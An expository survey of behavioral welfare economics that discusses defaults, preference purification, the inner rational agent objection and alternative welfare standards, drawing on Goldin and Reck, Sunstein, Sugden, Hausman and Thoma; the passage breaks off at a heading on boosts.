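Knowing d is a strong assumption. Suppose a person chooses tea from a printed menu but coffee when a waiter reads out the options. One theory is that people choose the drink they prefer when reading and the other drink when listening. A second theory is the reverse. A planner could use either theory alone to infer which drink the person prefers, but the two theories give opposite answers and fit the choices equally well. A planner who considers both possible can learn nothing about the person's taste from these choices. This problem has a close parallel in a theorem about machine learning. It doesn't arise if the planner has only one theory of error and also allows that the person may make no mistakes.

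### The people who follow the default

A planner who can't learn what default followers want from their own choices may be able to learn it from other people's. *Which Way To Nudge?* (Goldin 2015) discusses the car insurance defaults that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had to set in the 1990s. New Jersey chose a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue, while Pennsylvania chose one with the full right to sue. Drivers in both states could switch, but some kept the default.

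Drivers who would pick the same policy under either default get the policy they want, apart from the trouble of switching. The state should therefore set the default to suit the drivers who accept whichever default is set. Goldin argues that earlier advice overlooked this because it was based on what the majority of all choosers prefer. The preferences of drivers who accept the default are also the hardest to discover, because their choices depend on it. A planner can avoid this problem if there is independent reason to think one option is better, or if the choice matters greatly to others, as with organ donation. Goldin thinks most decisions about defaults meet neither condition.

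*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) develops a method for such cases and applies it to Madrian and Shea's data on automatic enrollment in a retirement savings plan at a large American health care and insurance company. In April 1998, the company replaced its opt-in rule with automatic enrollment at a default contribution of 3 percent of salary. It added 50 cents for each dollar that employees contributed, up to 6 percent of salary. Participation was 49.1 percent under the old rule and 85.9 percent under the new one.

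Each employee faced only one rule, so nobody can point to a particular person who would have chosen differently under the other. But the totals allow Goldin and Reck to divide the workforce:

- About 49 percent want to be in the plan, because that many joined when they had to take action to do so.
- About 14 percent want to be out, because that many left when leaving took action.
- The remaining 37 percent follow the default.

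The 63 percent who choose consistently include everyone in the first two groups. Of these, 49.1/63.2, or 78 percent, want to be in the plan. The share of all workers who want to be in is between 49 percent, if none of the default followers do, and 86 percent, if they all do.

These figures depend on four assumptions.

- **The default doesn't change what people want.** This would fail if workers took the default as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck doubt that they did, because employees who had joined under the opt-in rule didn't move their contributions toward the new default rate.
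- **The two cohorts are comparable.** The firm didn't assign workers to the rules at random. It hired one group before the change and the other after it. Madrian and Shea found that the groups had similar observable characteristics, which makes it likely that they also had similar preferences but can't prove it. If the later recruits were keener to save for reasons that the records don't capture, the method would mistake part of that difference for an effect of the default.
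- **Consistent choosers choose what they prefer.** This fails if someone stays out under both rules only because of present bias.
- **Nobody does the reverse of the default.** A contrarian who joined only when it took effort, and left if enrolled automatically, would look like a consistent chooser. Every demographic group in the data participated more under automatic enrollment. This fits the assumption, although a few contrarians could be hidden in any group. If the planner drops the assumption, the share who want to be in could be anywhere from 35 to 100 percent.

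Even with all four assumptions, the planner knows nothing about the preferences of the 37 percent whose participation depends on the default. Goldin and Reck treat this as a selection problem, like estimating a population's opinions from a survey that some people didn't answer. To solve it, Goldin and Reck have to know how the 37 percent differ from everyone else. The table shows how their estimates change as they add assumptions about this difference.

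| Added assumption | Default followers who want to be in | All workers who want to be in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Followers are no keener on the plan than consistent choosers | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| Followers want the same as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| Followers want the same as consistent choosers with the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| People follow the default when they have little at stake, within each such group | 56% | 69% |

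The data are evidence against the simple assumption that people who follow the default have the same preferences as people who choose consistently. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to want to be in the plan. If the same pattern holds within income groups, default followers are less likely to want to be in the plan than the consistent choosers from whom the planner is trying to learn.

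All three precise estimates suggest that most default followers would rather be enrolled, which favors automatic enrollment. But the lowest, 56 percent, has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so it is compatible with a slight majority preferring not to be enrolled. A head count also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses, so a worker who would mildly like to save counts the same as one who needs the money for rent. Goldin and Reck show that a planner could estimate these gains and losses from how participation changes with price under each default, though this takes further assumptions and data that the firm's records don't provide.

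Some evidence bears on whether present bias distorts the results. Young, low-paid employees were the least likely to want to be in the plan. They may have been more impatient, but they also had a good reason to stay out, because the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years at the firm and many of them would leave before then. Goldin and Reck found that the groups whose consistent choosers were most in favor of the plan were also the most likely to still be at the firm two years later. This suggests that workers had sensible expectations about their own careers. It doesn't fully rule out bias, because impatient people may also change jobs more often.

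A planner could learn more directly about people who follow the default by making it easier to resist. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for a company that asks to use its customers' data. At first, 40 percent agree when they have to opt in and 65 percent when they have to opt out, so 75 percent choose consistently. After the company simplifies its privacy controls, the figures are 45 and 50 percent, and 95 percent choose consistently. The share known to want to agree has risen by 5 points and the share choosing consistently by 20, so only a quarter of the people who stopped following the default want the company to use their data. Among those who chose consistently from the start, 53 percent do. In this example, a planner who had assumed that followers resemble everyone else would have set the wrong default for most of the people who later stopped following it.

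### Learning from choosers in good conditions

Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, sketches a general program built on this kind of inference. Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, that no planner can collect it, and that market prices combine it automatically. Sunstein keeps the distrust of planners but allows that choosers err too. Rather than decide for themselves what is good for people, planners would find out what people choose when conditions favor good decisions. Sunstein proposes five questions:

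- What do people choose if irrelevant frames don't affect them?
- What do they choose if they are informed?
- What do they choose if they make an active choice?
- What do they choose when free of biases such as present bias and unrealistic optimism?
- What do they choose when they pay attention to everything that matters?

Goldin and Reck's method addresses the question about frames, and experiments can address others. For example, researchers can tell some car buyers about fuel costs and see what they buy. Sunstein adds that the answers apply to other people only if their situations are similar. This condition matters in the pension data, where the low-paid workers who were most likely to follow the default also seem to have had less reason to join.

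Sunstein's main example is fuel economy standards for cars. During the Obama administration, the US Department of Transportation estimated that its standards would bring $633 billion in benefits over 15 years, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. These savings probably should not count as a benefit of regulation if buyers had already considered them and preferred a faster or more comfortable car. But if buyers had overlooked the savings, the standards might give them what they would have chosen with full attention.

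The evidence on car buyers is mixed. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave buyers information about fuel economy and found that this didn't change which vehicles they chose, so a lack of information was probably not the problem. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues studied what happened when two manufacturers admitted in 2012 that they had overstated the fuel economy of some models. They estimated that buyers treated an extra dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 15 to 38 cents on the price of the car. They attribute this to shortsightedness, and Sunstein also considers inattention.

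Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, objects that their conclusion assumes an unbiased buyer would take the official ratings at face value. Real buyers may also consider their own driving style, their experience with similar cars and what friends have told them. They may distrust the ratings, which had just proved wrong in this case. Sugden doesn't show that these considerations account for the whole gap, and 15 cents on the dollar is a large discount to explain this way. But he is right to question the inference, because a planner can't tell how much of the gap is error without an independent account of how buyers form their beliefs.

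Sugden also argues that Sunstein has reversed Hayek's problem. Hayek held that people know things about their own circumstances that a planner can't learn, so behavior that looks irrational to the planner may be sensible. In behavioral welfare economics, the planner usually knows something the chooser has missed. The five questions reduce the planner's reliance on personal opinion but, like Bernheim's method, don't remove it.

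Sugden's more basic objection is that "bias" and "error" have meaning only by comparison with a correct preference that doesn't depend on context. Psychologists' explanations of why choices depend on context don't involve any such preference. The objection matters little for the shopper with false beliefs about washing machines, whose mistake is about a fact, but much more for the workers who follow the default. Goldin and Reck estimate what these workers want by assuming that each has a preference about joining the plan. They accept that someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preferences relevant to welfare should stop at the 78 percent figure for consistent choosers. A planner who stops there has no estimate for the 37 percent whose participation depends on the default.

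## The objection that there is no inner rational agent

The workers who follow a pension default may have no hidden preference about joining. Infante and colleagues make this kind of objection to preference purification in general, and its critics disagree about where it goes wrong.

### The argument step by step

1. A planner who purifies preferences judges a policy by what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
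2. These error-free choices must rank all the relevant options and be the same in every frame. If they also varied with the frame, they couldn't tell the planner which frame to pick.
3. They express people's own judgments about what is good for them, not objective facts such as their health or income.
4. No outside fact makes these judgments consistent, so people's own reasoning has to do it.
5. Neither psychology nor decision theory describes a way of reasoning that would give everyone a complete ranking unaffected by frames.
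6. So purification credits people with an ability for which there is no evidence.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, call this ability the inner rational agent and picture it as trapped inside a psychological shell. Lapses of attention give the agent bad information, limited cognitive ability spoils its calculations, and weak self-control keeps it from carrying out its decisions. Purification means working out what the agent would do if the shell worked properly. Infante and colleagues accept that no economist literally believes in such an agent, but they argue that economists who purify preferences proceed as if people were built this way. Thaler and Sunstein made fun of conventional economists for writing about "Econs", imaginary people who always choose well. Infante and colleagues reply that behavioral welfare economics still relies on an Econ, though a faulty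 one.

They find the same picture in an article by Hausman and Welch, who worry that nudges weaken people's control over their own evaluations and choices. A real person's evaluations always depend on psychological mechanisms, including those that nudges use, so the "person" who loses control seems to be someone separate from that psychology, whom only rational persuasion can reach.

Complicated energy tariffs are an easy case for the planner because step 3 doesn't apply to them. The planner can rank the tariffs by price, without assuming that a household could have reasoned its way to a consistent ranking. It can't use prices to rank a mug against $5 or cake against fruit.

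Infante and colleagues defend step 3 by asking what purification would otherwise be for. A planner with an objective measure of well-being could apply it directly and ignore what people would choose in imaginary conditions. Hausman answers that people usually know a lot about what benefits them, so their preferences are often good evidence about their well-being, even though well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences. Removing errors would then improve the evidence. This explains why a planner might purify preferences, but the planner still needs the improved evidence to favor either cake or fruit.

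The case for step 5 begins with psychology. When people choose between foods, the weight they give to taste or health depends on how much attention it gets, and the display directs their attention. Infante and colleagues point out that calling one pattern of attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to this explanation. That alone doesn't prove there is no mistake. A psychologist could explain why a child wrote 7 × 8 = 54 without mentioning that the answer is wrong. But arithmetic provides a standard that doesn't depend on how the child thinks, and a planner who wants to correct someone's choice of cake needs such a standard too.

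### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein wrote that Econs, unlike real people, think like Albert Einstein and have the memory of an IBM supercomputer and the willpower of Mahatma Gandhi. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all these powers and knows everything in every publication and database. He is otherwise the same as Joe, an ordinary man who picks whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed in front, and would pay a little extra for it. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's true preferences. So Carolyn, the cafeteria director, needs to know whether the display affects SuperReasoner as well.

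The economist Michael Bacharach gave one reason to think that SuperReasoner could obey all the axioms of decision theory and still follow the display. Joe may see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back" on one day, and as "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back" on another, and prefer the food at the front each time. To him these are four different options, so he hasn't contradicted himself. His choices are contradictory only if an economist treats cake at the front and cake at the back as the same option. Bacharach argued that decision theory has no rule for deciding whether they are the same, because it applies only once someone has described the options. Bernheim and Rangel do offer a rule, which would make the position of the cake part of the frame, but they offer it as guidance for planners, so Joe isn't irrational if he sees his options differently.

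Hausman's definition of preference gives SuperReasoner less freedom because it counts only what is relevant to the value of the options. If the position of the cake is not relevant, SuperReasoner can't judge that cake is better than fruit when it is in front and worse when it is behind. But he may not judge either food to be better. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula for weighing one against the other. He also shares Joe's inclination to take whatever is in front. His self-control would let him resist if he had concluded that the other food was better, but he has not. Infante and colleagues think he would break no principle of sound reasoning by taking the food in front.

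A defender of purification could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. One common argument for consistency is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences might pay a little for each of several swaps and end up with what they had at the start. But a person without a ranking can avoid this by refusing every exchange, although what they end up with then depends entirely on what they started with. And even if rationality did require a ranking, SuperReasoner might have to rank some options arbitrarily, for instance by resolving always to take fruit. Carolyn would learn nothing about Joe from this, because he has made no such resolution.

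Infante and colleagues assume that SuperReasoner's reasons leave cake and fruit unranked, so their thought experiment doesn't prove that the display would affect him. But purification works in general only if reasons always rank the options, and nobody has given grounds to believe that they do.

Thaler and Sunstein draw on psychologists who distinguish a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, reflective System 2, so a planner might look for the inner agent in System 2 and try to identify its preferences. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking need not be consistent thinking. They add that System 1 evolved first, so it must once have produced reasonably successful actions alone. System 2 came later and may only help when System 1 runs into difficulty, without being able to make every decision itself. This evolutionary story is speculative, but the reply doesn't depend on it. Daniel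 Kahneman, who did much to popularize the two systems, argued in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones. The two-system picture fits a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit better than it fits someone who takes the nearest dessert without struggling against anything.

### Savage changes his mind

Savage's response to the Allais paradox looks like a successful case of preference purification. When he first saw the problem, he chose the certain sum in the first situation and a chance at the larger prize in the second, which violated his own axioms. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

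| Ticket drawn | First situation: certain sum | First situation: gamble | Second situation: 11% chance | Second situation: 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option, so Savage ignored them. That left the same choice in both situations, between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain sum, so he kept his first choice, reversed the second, and concluded that he had corrected an error.

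Infante and colleagues instead describe Savage as having two inclinations that conflicted with his theory. He consulted a third, about a choice that wasn't part of the original problem, and let it decide because he trusted it more. That was reasonable, but he could have reflected in another order and reached a different conclusion. Savage wrote that deduction is of little help in such cases. His example shows that someone who accepts the axioms can find preferences that fit them and that he is willing to live with, but it doesn't show which preferences are hidden in people who make the Allais choices and have never accepted the axioms.

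The formula that Bleichrodt and colleagues devised for the unconscious patient would correct the Allais choices without any reflection by the chooser. It relies on prospect theory, which replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, let g be the utility of $500,000, and let h be the additional utility of winning $2,500,000 instead. Someone makes both Allais choices if

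[w(1) − w(0.99)] · g > w(0.10) · h > [w(0.11) − w(0.10)] · g.

The difference between 99 percent and certainty therefore has to carry more weight than the difference between 10 and 11 percent, which agrees with most estimates of how people weigh probabilities. The correction replaces w(p) with p, as if the chooser had misjudged the odds. But the experimenter has told the chooser the odds. Someone who had just read that a gamble has a 1 percent chance of paying nothing would presumably say, if asked, that the chance is 1 percent. People who make the Allais choices act as if they had false beliefs about the odds, but they don't have them, so it is unclear what error the correction removes.

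Infante and colleagues would still let the physician use the formula, but they would call this regularization, which means adjusting a patient's answers until they fit the theory the physician wants to use. Similarly, an economist who models where unemployed people live may have to give each of them one home address, including those who have two homes or none, without claiming to have discovered where they truly live. Bleichrodt and colleagues come close to this view when they concede that the existence of true preferences is controversial and defend their assumptions as the best available for decisions that have to rely on poor data. But a physician who has only regularized the answers can't justify an operation by claiming that the patient really wanted it.

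### Joe at the mirror

Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents, but he denies that purification needs them. He imagines a person who cares about health and appearance and deeply regrets occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts seem to show that the person truly prefers fruit to cake. Hausman would reject step 6, because anyone can draw this conclusion without assuming that a perfect reasoner inside the person has weighed everything.

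In their reply, Infante and colleagues describe a Joe who cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, and who thinks a person can stick too rigidly to resolutions. When he is hungry and the cake is in front of him, he decides that this is a time for pleasure. Later, when he is no longer hungry, he sees his waistline in a mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he had only had enough money for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. A planner who sides with Joe at the mirror has to explain what was wrong with his reasoning in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when he gives it.

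Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias, but there can be several apparently unbiased ways to ask. An experimenter can let people choose between two options, or ask how much money each option is worth to them. For some pairs, people systematically choose one option but put a higher price on the other, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

Hausman's example is persuasive as he tells it, and Infante and colleagues answer it partly by changing it. Some people may be as he describes, and would admit in the cafeteria that they were making a mistake. But their reply shows that later regret is not enough to identify such people.

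### Two readings of "as judged by themselves"

Whether people acknowledge a mistake while they are making it is also important in Sugden's dispute with Sunstein. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "better off, as judged by themselves". One refers to judgments that people actually make, even if they fail to act on them. For example, when Thaler saw his dinner guests filling up on cashew nuts, he took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. They could have gone to the kitchen for more, so the natural explanation is that they had wanted to stop even while they were eating.

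The other meaning refers to the judgments people would make if they were free of error. Sugden's example is Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and thinks it sensible until he has a heart attack. Bill might have eaten differently if he had been better informed, but he didn't regard his diet as a mistake at the time, so a planner who nudged him toward less fat would have been relying on the planner's own judgment. Sugden doesn't argue that this would be wrong, only that it is misleading to describe the nudge as making Bill better off "as judged by himself". Because Bill's belief about his heart is false, it is easier to correct than Joe's taste for cake, but correcting it doesn't determine how much pleasure Bill would give up for a lower risk.

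Sugden suspected that few people admit to problems of self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any such problem, large or small, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden replied that the question covered every area of life and began by telling people that many others believe they have such a problem, which is itself a nudge. He preferred to look at how many people use devices to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. Gamblers used it about 3,000 times a week, or once for every 900 users. This test probably errs in the other direction and understates self-control problems, because many gamblers have no problem and some who do will not press the button.

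Sunstein and Sugden disagree more deeply about people who have no settled preference to begin with. Sunstein's example is Thomas, who is unsure about an operation. He will agree to it if his doctor recommends it and emphasizes what he could lose by refusing, and refuse if the doctor recommends against it and emphasizes what he could lose by agreeing. Either way, he thinks he is better off. As with Mary's health plans, Sunstein thinks the criterion can rule out only advice that would leave Thomas unhappy with the result.

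Sugden doubts even this, because Thomas's satisfaction may not last. Shortly before the operation, he might read a website that emphasizes the risks and wish that he had refused. The doctor has put Thomas in a context in which he favors the operation, rather than replacing his old preference with a new one, and another context may change his mind. Because his judgment depends on the context, it can't be used to choose the context. The criterion requires something more stable, which true preferences were supposed to provide.

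*A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, in which Sugden defends his 2018 book, describes Sunstein's later answer as brisk. In Sugden's paraphrase, Sunstein argues that the cases are too important to wait for philosophers and the errors too obvious to need a definition. That is a fair answer about people who forget to take their pills, but it doesn't help with Thomas, because nobody can point to his error.

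### Consistency without an inner agent

Purification could avoid the inner agent if "free of error" described people's attitudes rather than the reasoning behind them. Procedural rationality depends on how people arrived at their attitudes, while structural rationality depends only on whether those attitudes fit together. People's attitudes can fit together by luck, or because a friend pointed out a conflict. On a structural account, Joe's true preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences all fit together and who is otherwise as much like the real Joe as possible. This account rejects step 4, because the real Joe doesn't need to be able to reason his way to these preferences.

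Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires him to choose fruit over cake, and knows the choice is up to him, but intends to eat the cake. He could resolve the conflict between these attitudes by replacing his intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit, or by dropping his intention to stay healthy. Either way he changes one attitude, but he ends up intending to eat fruit in the first case and cake in the second.

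A defender can reply that giving up on health would probably create conflicts elsewhere in Joe's life. If there is still a tie, the defender can adopt Hausman's view that preferences are evidence about welfare, and break the tie with the general knowledge that health is good for people. This reply makes purification more psychologically plausible. But that knowledge is about people in general, so the planner makes the decisive judgment, not Joe. And the Joe who stood at the mirror may have no conflict to repair, since he values both health and pleasure and never resolved to eat fruit on every occasion.

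### Desires and preferences

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of the objection but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives it. Thoma begins with a dilemma about what true preferences are. If they are actual states of mind, everyone who makes inconsistent choices is acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible for most people who make the Allais choices. If they are only what people would prefer in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. Someone who had all public information might not want to read or learn, but that doesn't make reading useless to people who lack it.

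Thoma avoids this problem by treating desires as more basic than preferences. A cafeteria customer wants food to be tasty, healthy and cheap, and forms a preference between particular snacks only when it is time to choose. On this view, a choice is a mistake if it serves those desires badly. But suppose one snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third is cheap and healthy but bland. The customer's desires may be too vague to determine which is best. A planner who picks one anyway treats the customer's interests as more precise than they are. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) develops this point to argue that preference purification is futile, because economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy.

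Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Thoma interprets conflicting choices as different permissible ways of balancing the same desires. If a customer takes chocolate or a banana depending on the display, there may be no fact about which is better for them. If they never take licorice, wherever it is placed, then licorice probably serves their desires worse than the alternatives. This gives a planner a reason to rely on consistent choices without assuming that an inner agent made them. Thoma thus rejects step 2 of the original argument, because a planner doesn't need a complete ranking.

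Sugden replies that desires may be no more stable than preferences. In his view, people's choices depend on context because their sense of what matters depends on context. This weakens Thoma's explanation more than it weakens Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Even if a customer's desires change with every display, Carolyn has no reason to promote licorice if the customer never takes it. Sugden concedes that this part of the method involves no inner rational agent and that he was unfair to call it "rather unhelpful" in his book.

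Sugden still rejects Bernheim's way of deciding which choices to discard. He accepts it for the woman who picks the wrong box of fruit, but not for the experiment on compound interest. Sugden compares describing an investment by its growth rate and by its final payment to using two languages, neither of which is more correct. Someone with no training in finance probably doesn't value an investment by calculating the final payment and then discounting it, so Sugden thinks failing a test on this calculation doesn't show that their valuation was a mistake.

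Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, suggests a way to tell the two descriptions apart. People who know only the growth rate may be willing to pay to learn the final payment, while people who know the final payment may be unwilling to pay anything to learn the growth rate. If people behave this way, they are treating the payment as what they care about and the growth rate as a clue to it. This is a good answer because the standard comes from the choosers and not from financial theory. But it works because an investment has a final payment that people can misjudge, and there is no similar fact about cake and fruit that Joe would pay to learn.

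### Absent, incomplete or hidden

Infante and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to expect people to have consistent true preferences in the cases that interest behavioral welfare economists. They can sound as if they are making the stronger claim that nobody has true preferences, but that claim would be false. People want to pay less for the same electricity, and Thaler's guests wanted to stop eating nuts. Sugden accepts that some people have preferences that don't depend on context and need only a reminder or information to act on them.

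There is much better evidence that true preferences are sometimes incomplete. Hausman doesn't claim that reason ranks every pair of options, Thoma argues that vague desires often leave some unranked, and Bernheim's method allows for unranked pairs. Incompleteness alone means that inconsistent choices don't prove a mistake. Bernheim's approach also offers a way to look for incompleteness, by checking whether a person who understands the options still chooses x over y in one frame and y over x in another. No single ranking fits such choices.

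Having no preference is a different problem from having one that can't be inferred from choices. Benkert and Netzer's satisficing customer liked cake more than apples, but always took whichever came first. Joe may take whichever is in front because he has no preference between the two. Their choices would look the same to Carolyn. She could learn what the satisficer wants by asking for a careful comparison of the two foods, but Joe might have nothing to report however carefully he compared them. Similarly, some workers who follow a pension default may have a preference that their behavior conceals, and others may have none. An estimate of how many "want to be in" would count those with no preference as wanting to be in or out.

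So a planner needs to know why a person's choices vary, as Abrahamson (2024) argues in *Permissible preference purification*. Abrahamson accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context, but doesn't think economists should therefore stop using them to judge welfare. Economists should find the source of each inconsistency, because it determines whether a planner may correct the inconsistency and sometimes shows which option is better for the person. For example, if a customer takes the cake because a pillar hides fruit she would have preferred, moving the fruit corrects a mistake, but if she saw both and had no preference, moving it only changes what she eats.

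## Welfare standards that do not rely on hidden preferences

If a customer has no preference between cake and fruit, Carolyn needs another standard for arranging the food. She could judge the cafeteria by the options it gives people, by how people feel, by how well they can choose, or by what they have agreed to. None of these standards provides everything that true preferences were supposed to provide.

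### Opportunity

In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden proposes opportunity as the standard. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022) collects Sugden's statements of the rule. One set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other plus something the person might conceivably want. By this standard, more opportunity is in a person's interest whether or not their preferences are consistent. Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on the display, benefits from a cafeteria that sells both, and nobody needs to know which he prefers.

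The rule fits Sugden's reason for valuing markets. A competitive market tends to supply whatever people want and are willing to pay for, when they want it, whether their reasons are good or bad. He addresses this argument to citizens deciding which institutions to support, not to a planner who judges their lives from outside. Sugden compares himself to a financial adviser with a 30-year-old client. The adviser can recommend the larger of two pensions without knowing whether the client will one day spend it on a cruise, dementia care or homes for stray dogs. Such advice requires much less knowledge of people than trying to reconstruct their preferences.

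### A customer who pays to change her mind

Suppose a customer has an apple, pays $1 to swap it for cake when the cake is in front of her, and pays another $1 to swap back when the apple is in front of her. She ends up with her original apple and $2 less. This is a loss even by Bernheim and Rangel's cautious criterion, assuming she would never choose the apple alone when she could have the apple and $2. By Sugden's criterion, it was still good for her that both swaps were on offer. Fumagalli quotes Sugden's explanation that she can say she did what she wanted, when she wanted to, and that it was in her interest to be able to do so.

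Whether she would say this depends on how she regards her future choices. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, describes a "responsible agent" who treats the preferences she will later act on as her own, even if she doesn't know what they will be or wouldn't like them now. A responsible agent would be glad of the swaps, but another customer might regret the money she spent and wish someone had stopped her.

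Competition may limit the damage. *The responsibility criterion* presents a model in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers with inconsistent preferences. The resulting economy satisfies a criterion much like Sugden's, and on one interpretation such trading is benign overall. A trader who charges $1 for a swap presumably loses business to one who charges 50 cents. But competition doesn't limit how often the customer swaps, and a cafeteria with a single counter has no competitor.

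A harder case is a customer who knows she will keep swapping and asks the staff to refuse her. Sugden's formal analysis gives no value to being able to restrict one's future opportunities. Markets don't reliably provide such restrictions either, because if some firms sell ways to bind oneself, others will sell ways to escape. A constraint may therefore work only if the law forbids some voluntary transactions. Sugden considers these cases exceptional, but Fumagalli replies that people often constrain themselves. Sugden accepts that the criterion may need amending here, and he later conceded that his skepticism about self-control problems had perhaps been too casual.

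He has a better answer to the claim that having many options overwhelms people. Later research did not replicate Iyengar and Lepper's jam experiment, and he points out that Walmart and Amazon have prospered by offering enormous ranges of products.

### Bernheim's objections

The simple rule can't compare a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit with one that sells fruit and nuts, because neither menu contains the other. Sugden's defense of markets uses a different criterion, which concerns what groups of people can achieve by trading with one another. Take any group and any way its members could redistribute what they own among themselves. An economy satisfies this criterion if, for every such redistribution, one of two things is true:

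- The members could already choose it from the options the market gives them.
- It would leave at least one member with something unambiguously inferior to an option that member already has.

Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium satisfies the criterion. Bernheim objected in 2021 that an economy either satisfies the criterion or fails it, so it can't show which of two imperfect economies is better. Sugden agreed and sketched an extension, in which opportunity increases when the set of redistributions that meet the criterion expands. Opportunity in this sense increases when two economies separated by a barrier begin to trade freely. But prices change too, and some individuals may end up with fewer options. An argument addressed to each citizen has to show that the change was in these people's interest too, and it is hard to see why they should accept that.

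Bernheim also suspected that Sugden's criterion would often fail to distinguish between policies, as his own does before the planner discards any choices. Sugden replied that Bernheim's criterion has this problem because people choose inconsistently, whereas his own makes no reference to what people actually choose. Sugden is right about that, but Carolyn still can't use his criterion to choose between two layouts of the same food, because both give customers the same options.

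She could if the standard counted only the options that people notice. Fumagalli credits Bernheim with pointing out that people's actual opportunities can differ from the ones they perceive. A customer can hardly benefit from being able to buy fruit that she can't see behind a pillar. But a planner who counts only perceived options has to study what people overlook, which again means looking for mistakes.

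Bernheim suggested that behavioral welfare economists could also address their advice to citizens. Sugden accepts this for errors that people acknowledge. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who makes insurers prominently display the most important clauses. But he doubts that car buyers believe they neglect fuel costs. If they don't believe this, a planner can't justify fuel economy standards to them as help with a problem they recognize.

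### Measured well-being

A planner who wants to rank cake against fruit could measure how people feel, which Kahneman calls experienced utility. If m(t) is how good or bad a person feels at moment t, their experienced utility over a period is the total, ∫m(t)dt. For Joe, the total would include his pleasure in the cake and his regret at the mirror. A planner could compare cafeteria layouts in the same way, even if customers' choices gave no guidance. In life satisfaction surveys, people instead rate their lives as a whole, so they can include things that matter to them but barely affect their mood.

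The answers may depend on what people are thinking about at the time. Sugden cites Kahneman's maxim that nothing in life is as important as it seems while you are thinking about it, which describes the focusing illusion. Suppose a survey asks about pensions just before asking about life satisfaction. People who worry about retirement may then give lower ratings than they would if the order were reversed. The order of the questions would be another frame, and the planner would have to decide which order to trust.

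Asking people only how they feel at the moment should reduce this problem, because they don't have to judge their whole lives. But the total of these reports leaves out whatever people value without feeling it, such as the good a bequest will do after their death. A planner who maximizes experienced utility will sometimes overrule people who knowingly give up pleasure for something else.

### Inclusive rationality

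Inconsistent preferences may not need to be resolved. In *Escaping Paternalism* (2019), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman defend "inclusive rationality", the view that people are rational if they purposefully pursue their own ends within the constraints they face. On this view, people can be rational even if some of their preferences are circular. *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism* (Whitman and Rizzo 2021) gives the example of a diner who ranks pizza, hamburgers and spaghetti in a circle but prefers all three to sushi. The diner's preferences are settled enough to rule out the sushi restaurant, and the diner may reasonably decide that sorting out the rest isn't worth the trouble.

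Whitman and Rizzo accuse behavioral paternalists of finding a conflict within a person and then taking one side, usually the more socially respectable one. A common argument is that people eat too much sugar because their taste for it evolved when sugar was scarce. Whitman and Rizzo accept this history but reject the claim that people eat too much. They argue that people like sugar now, and that it makes sense to eat more of something that has become cheap.

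The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objects that, on this view, whatever people do must be best for them. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan worries that no evidence could count against the view. Whitman and Rizzo answer that they are agnostic, because without a consistent ranking nobody can prove that a choice was a mistake. They see this as a problem for the economist, not the chooser. They compare inclusive rationality to the theory of evolution, a research program that scientists judge by whether the specific explanations it suggests keep succeeding. They also allow that some people may be irrational in ways unrelated to consistency. For example, a person's impulses may compete for control without the person weighing them, or an addict may have risked losing the ability to stop and then lost it.

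This answers the charge that they think everyone chooses well. But an agnostic can't claim that leaving people alone is good for them either. Whitman and Rizzo therefore also distinguish between kinds of influence. They prefer help that people invite or impose on themselves to help that others impose, and they prefer information to manipulation. They reject graphic warnings on cigarettes partly because there is no clear point at which a risk is prominent enough. They suspect that in practice planners keep making the risk more prominent until people change their behavior as the planners want.

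### Boosts

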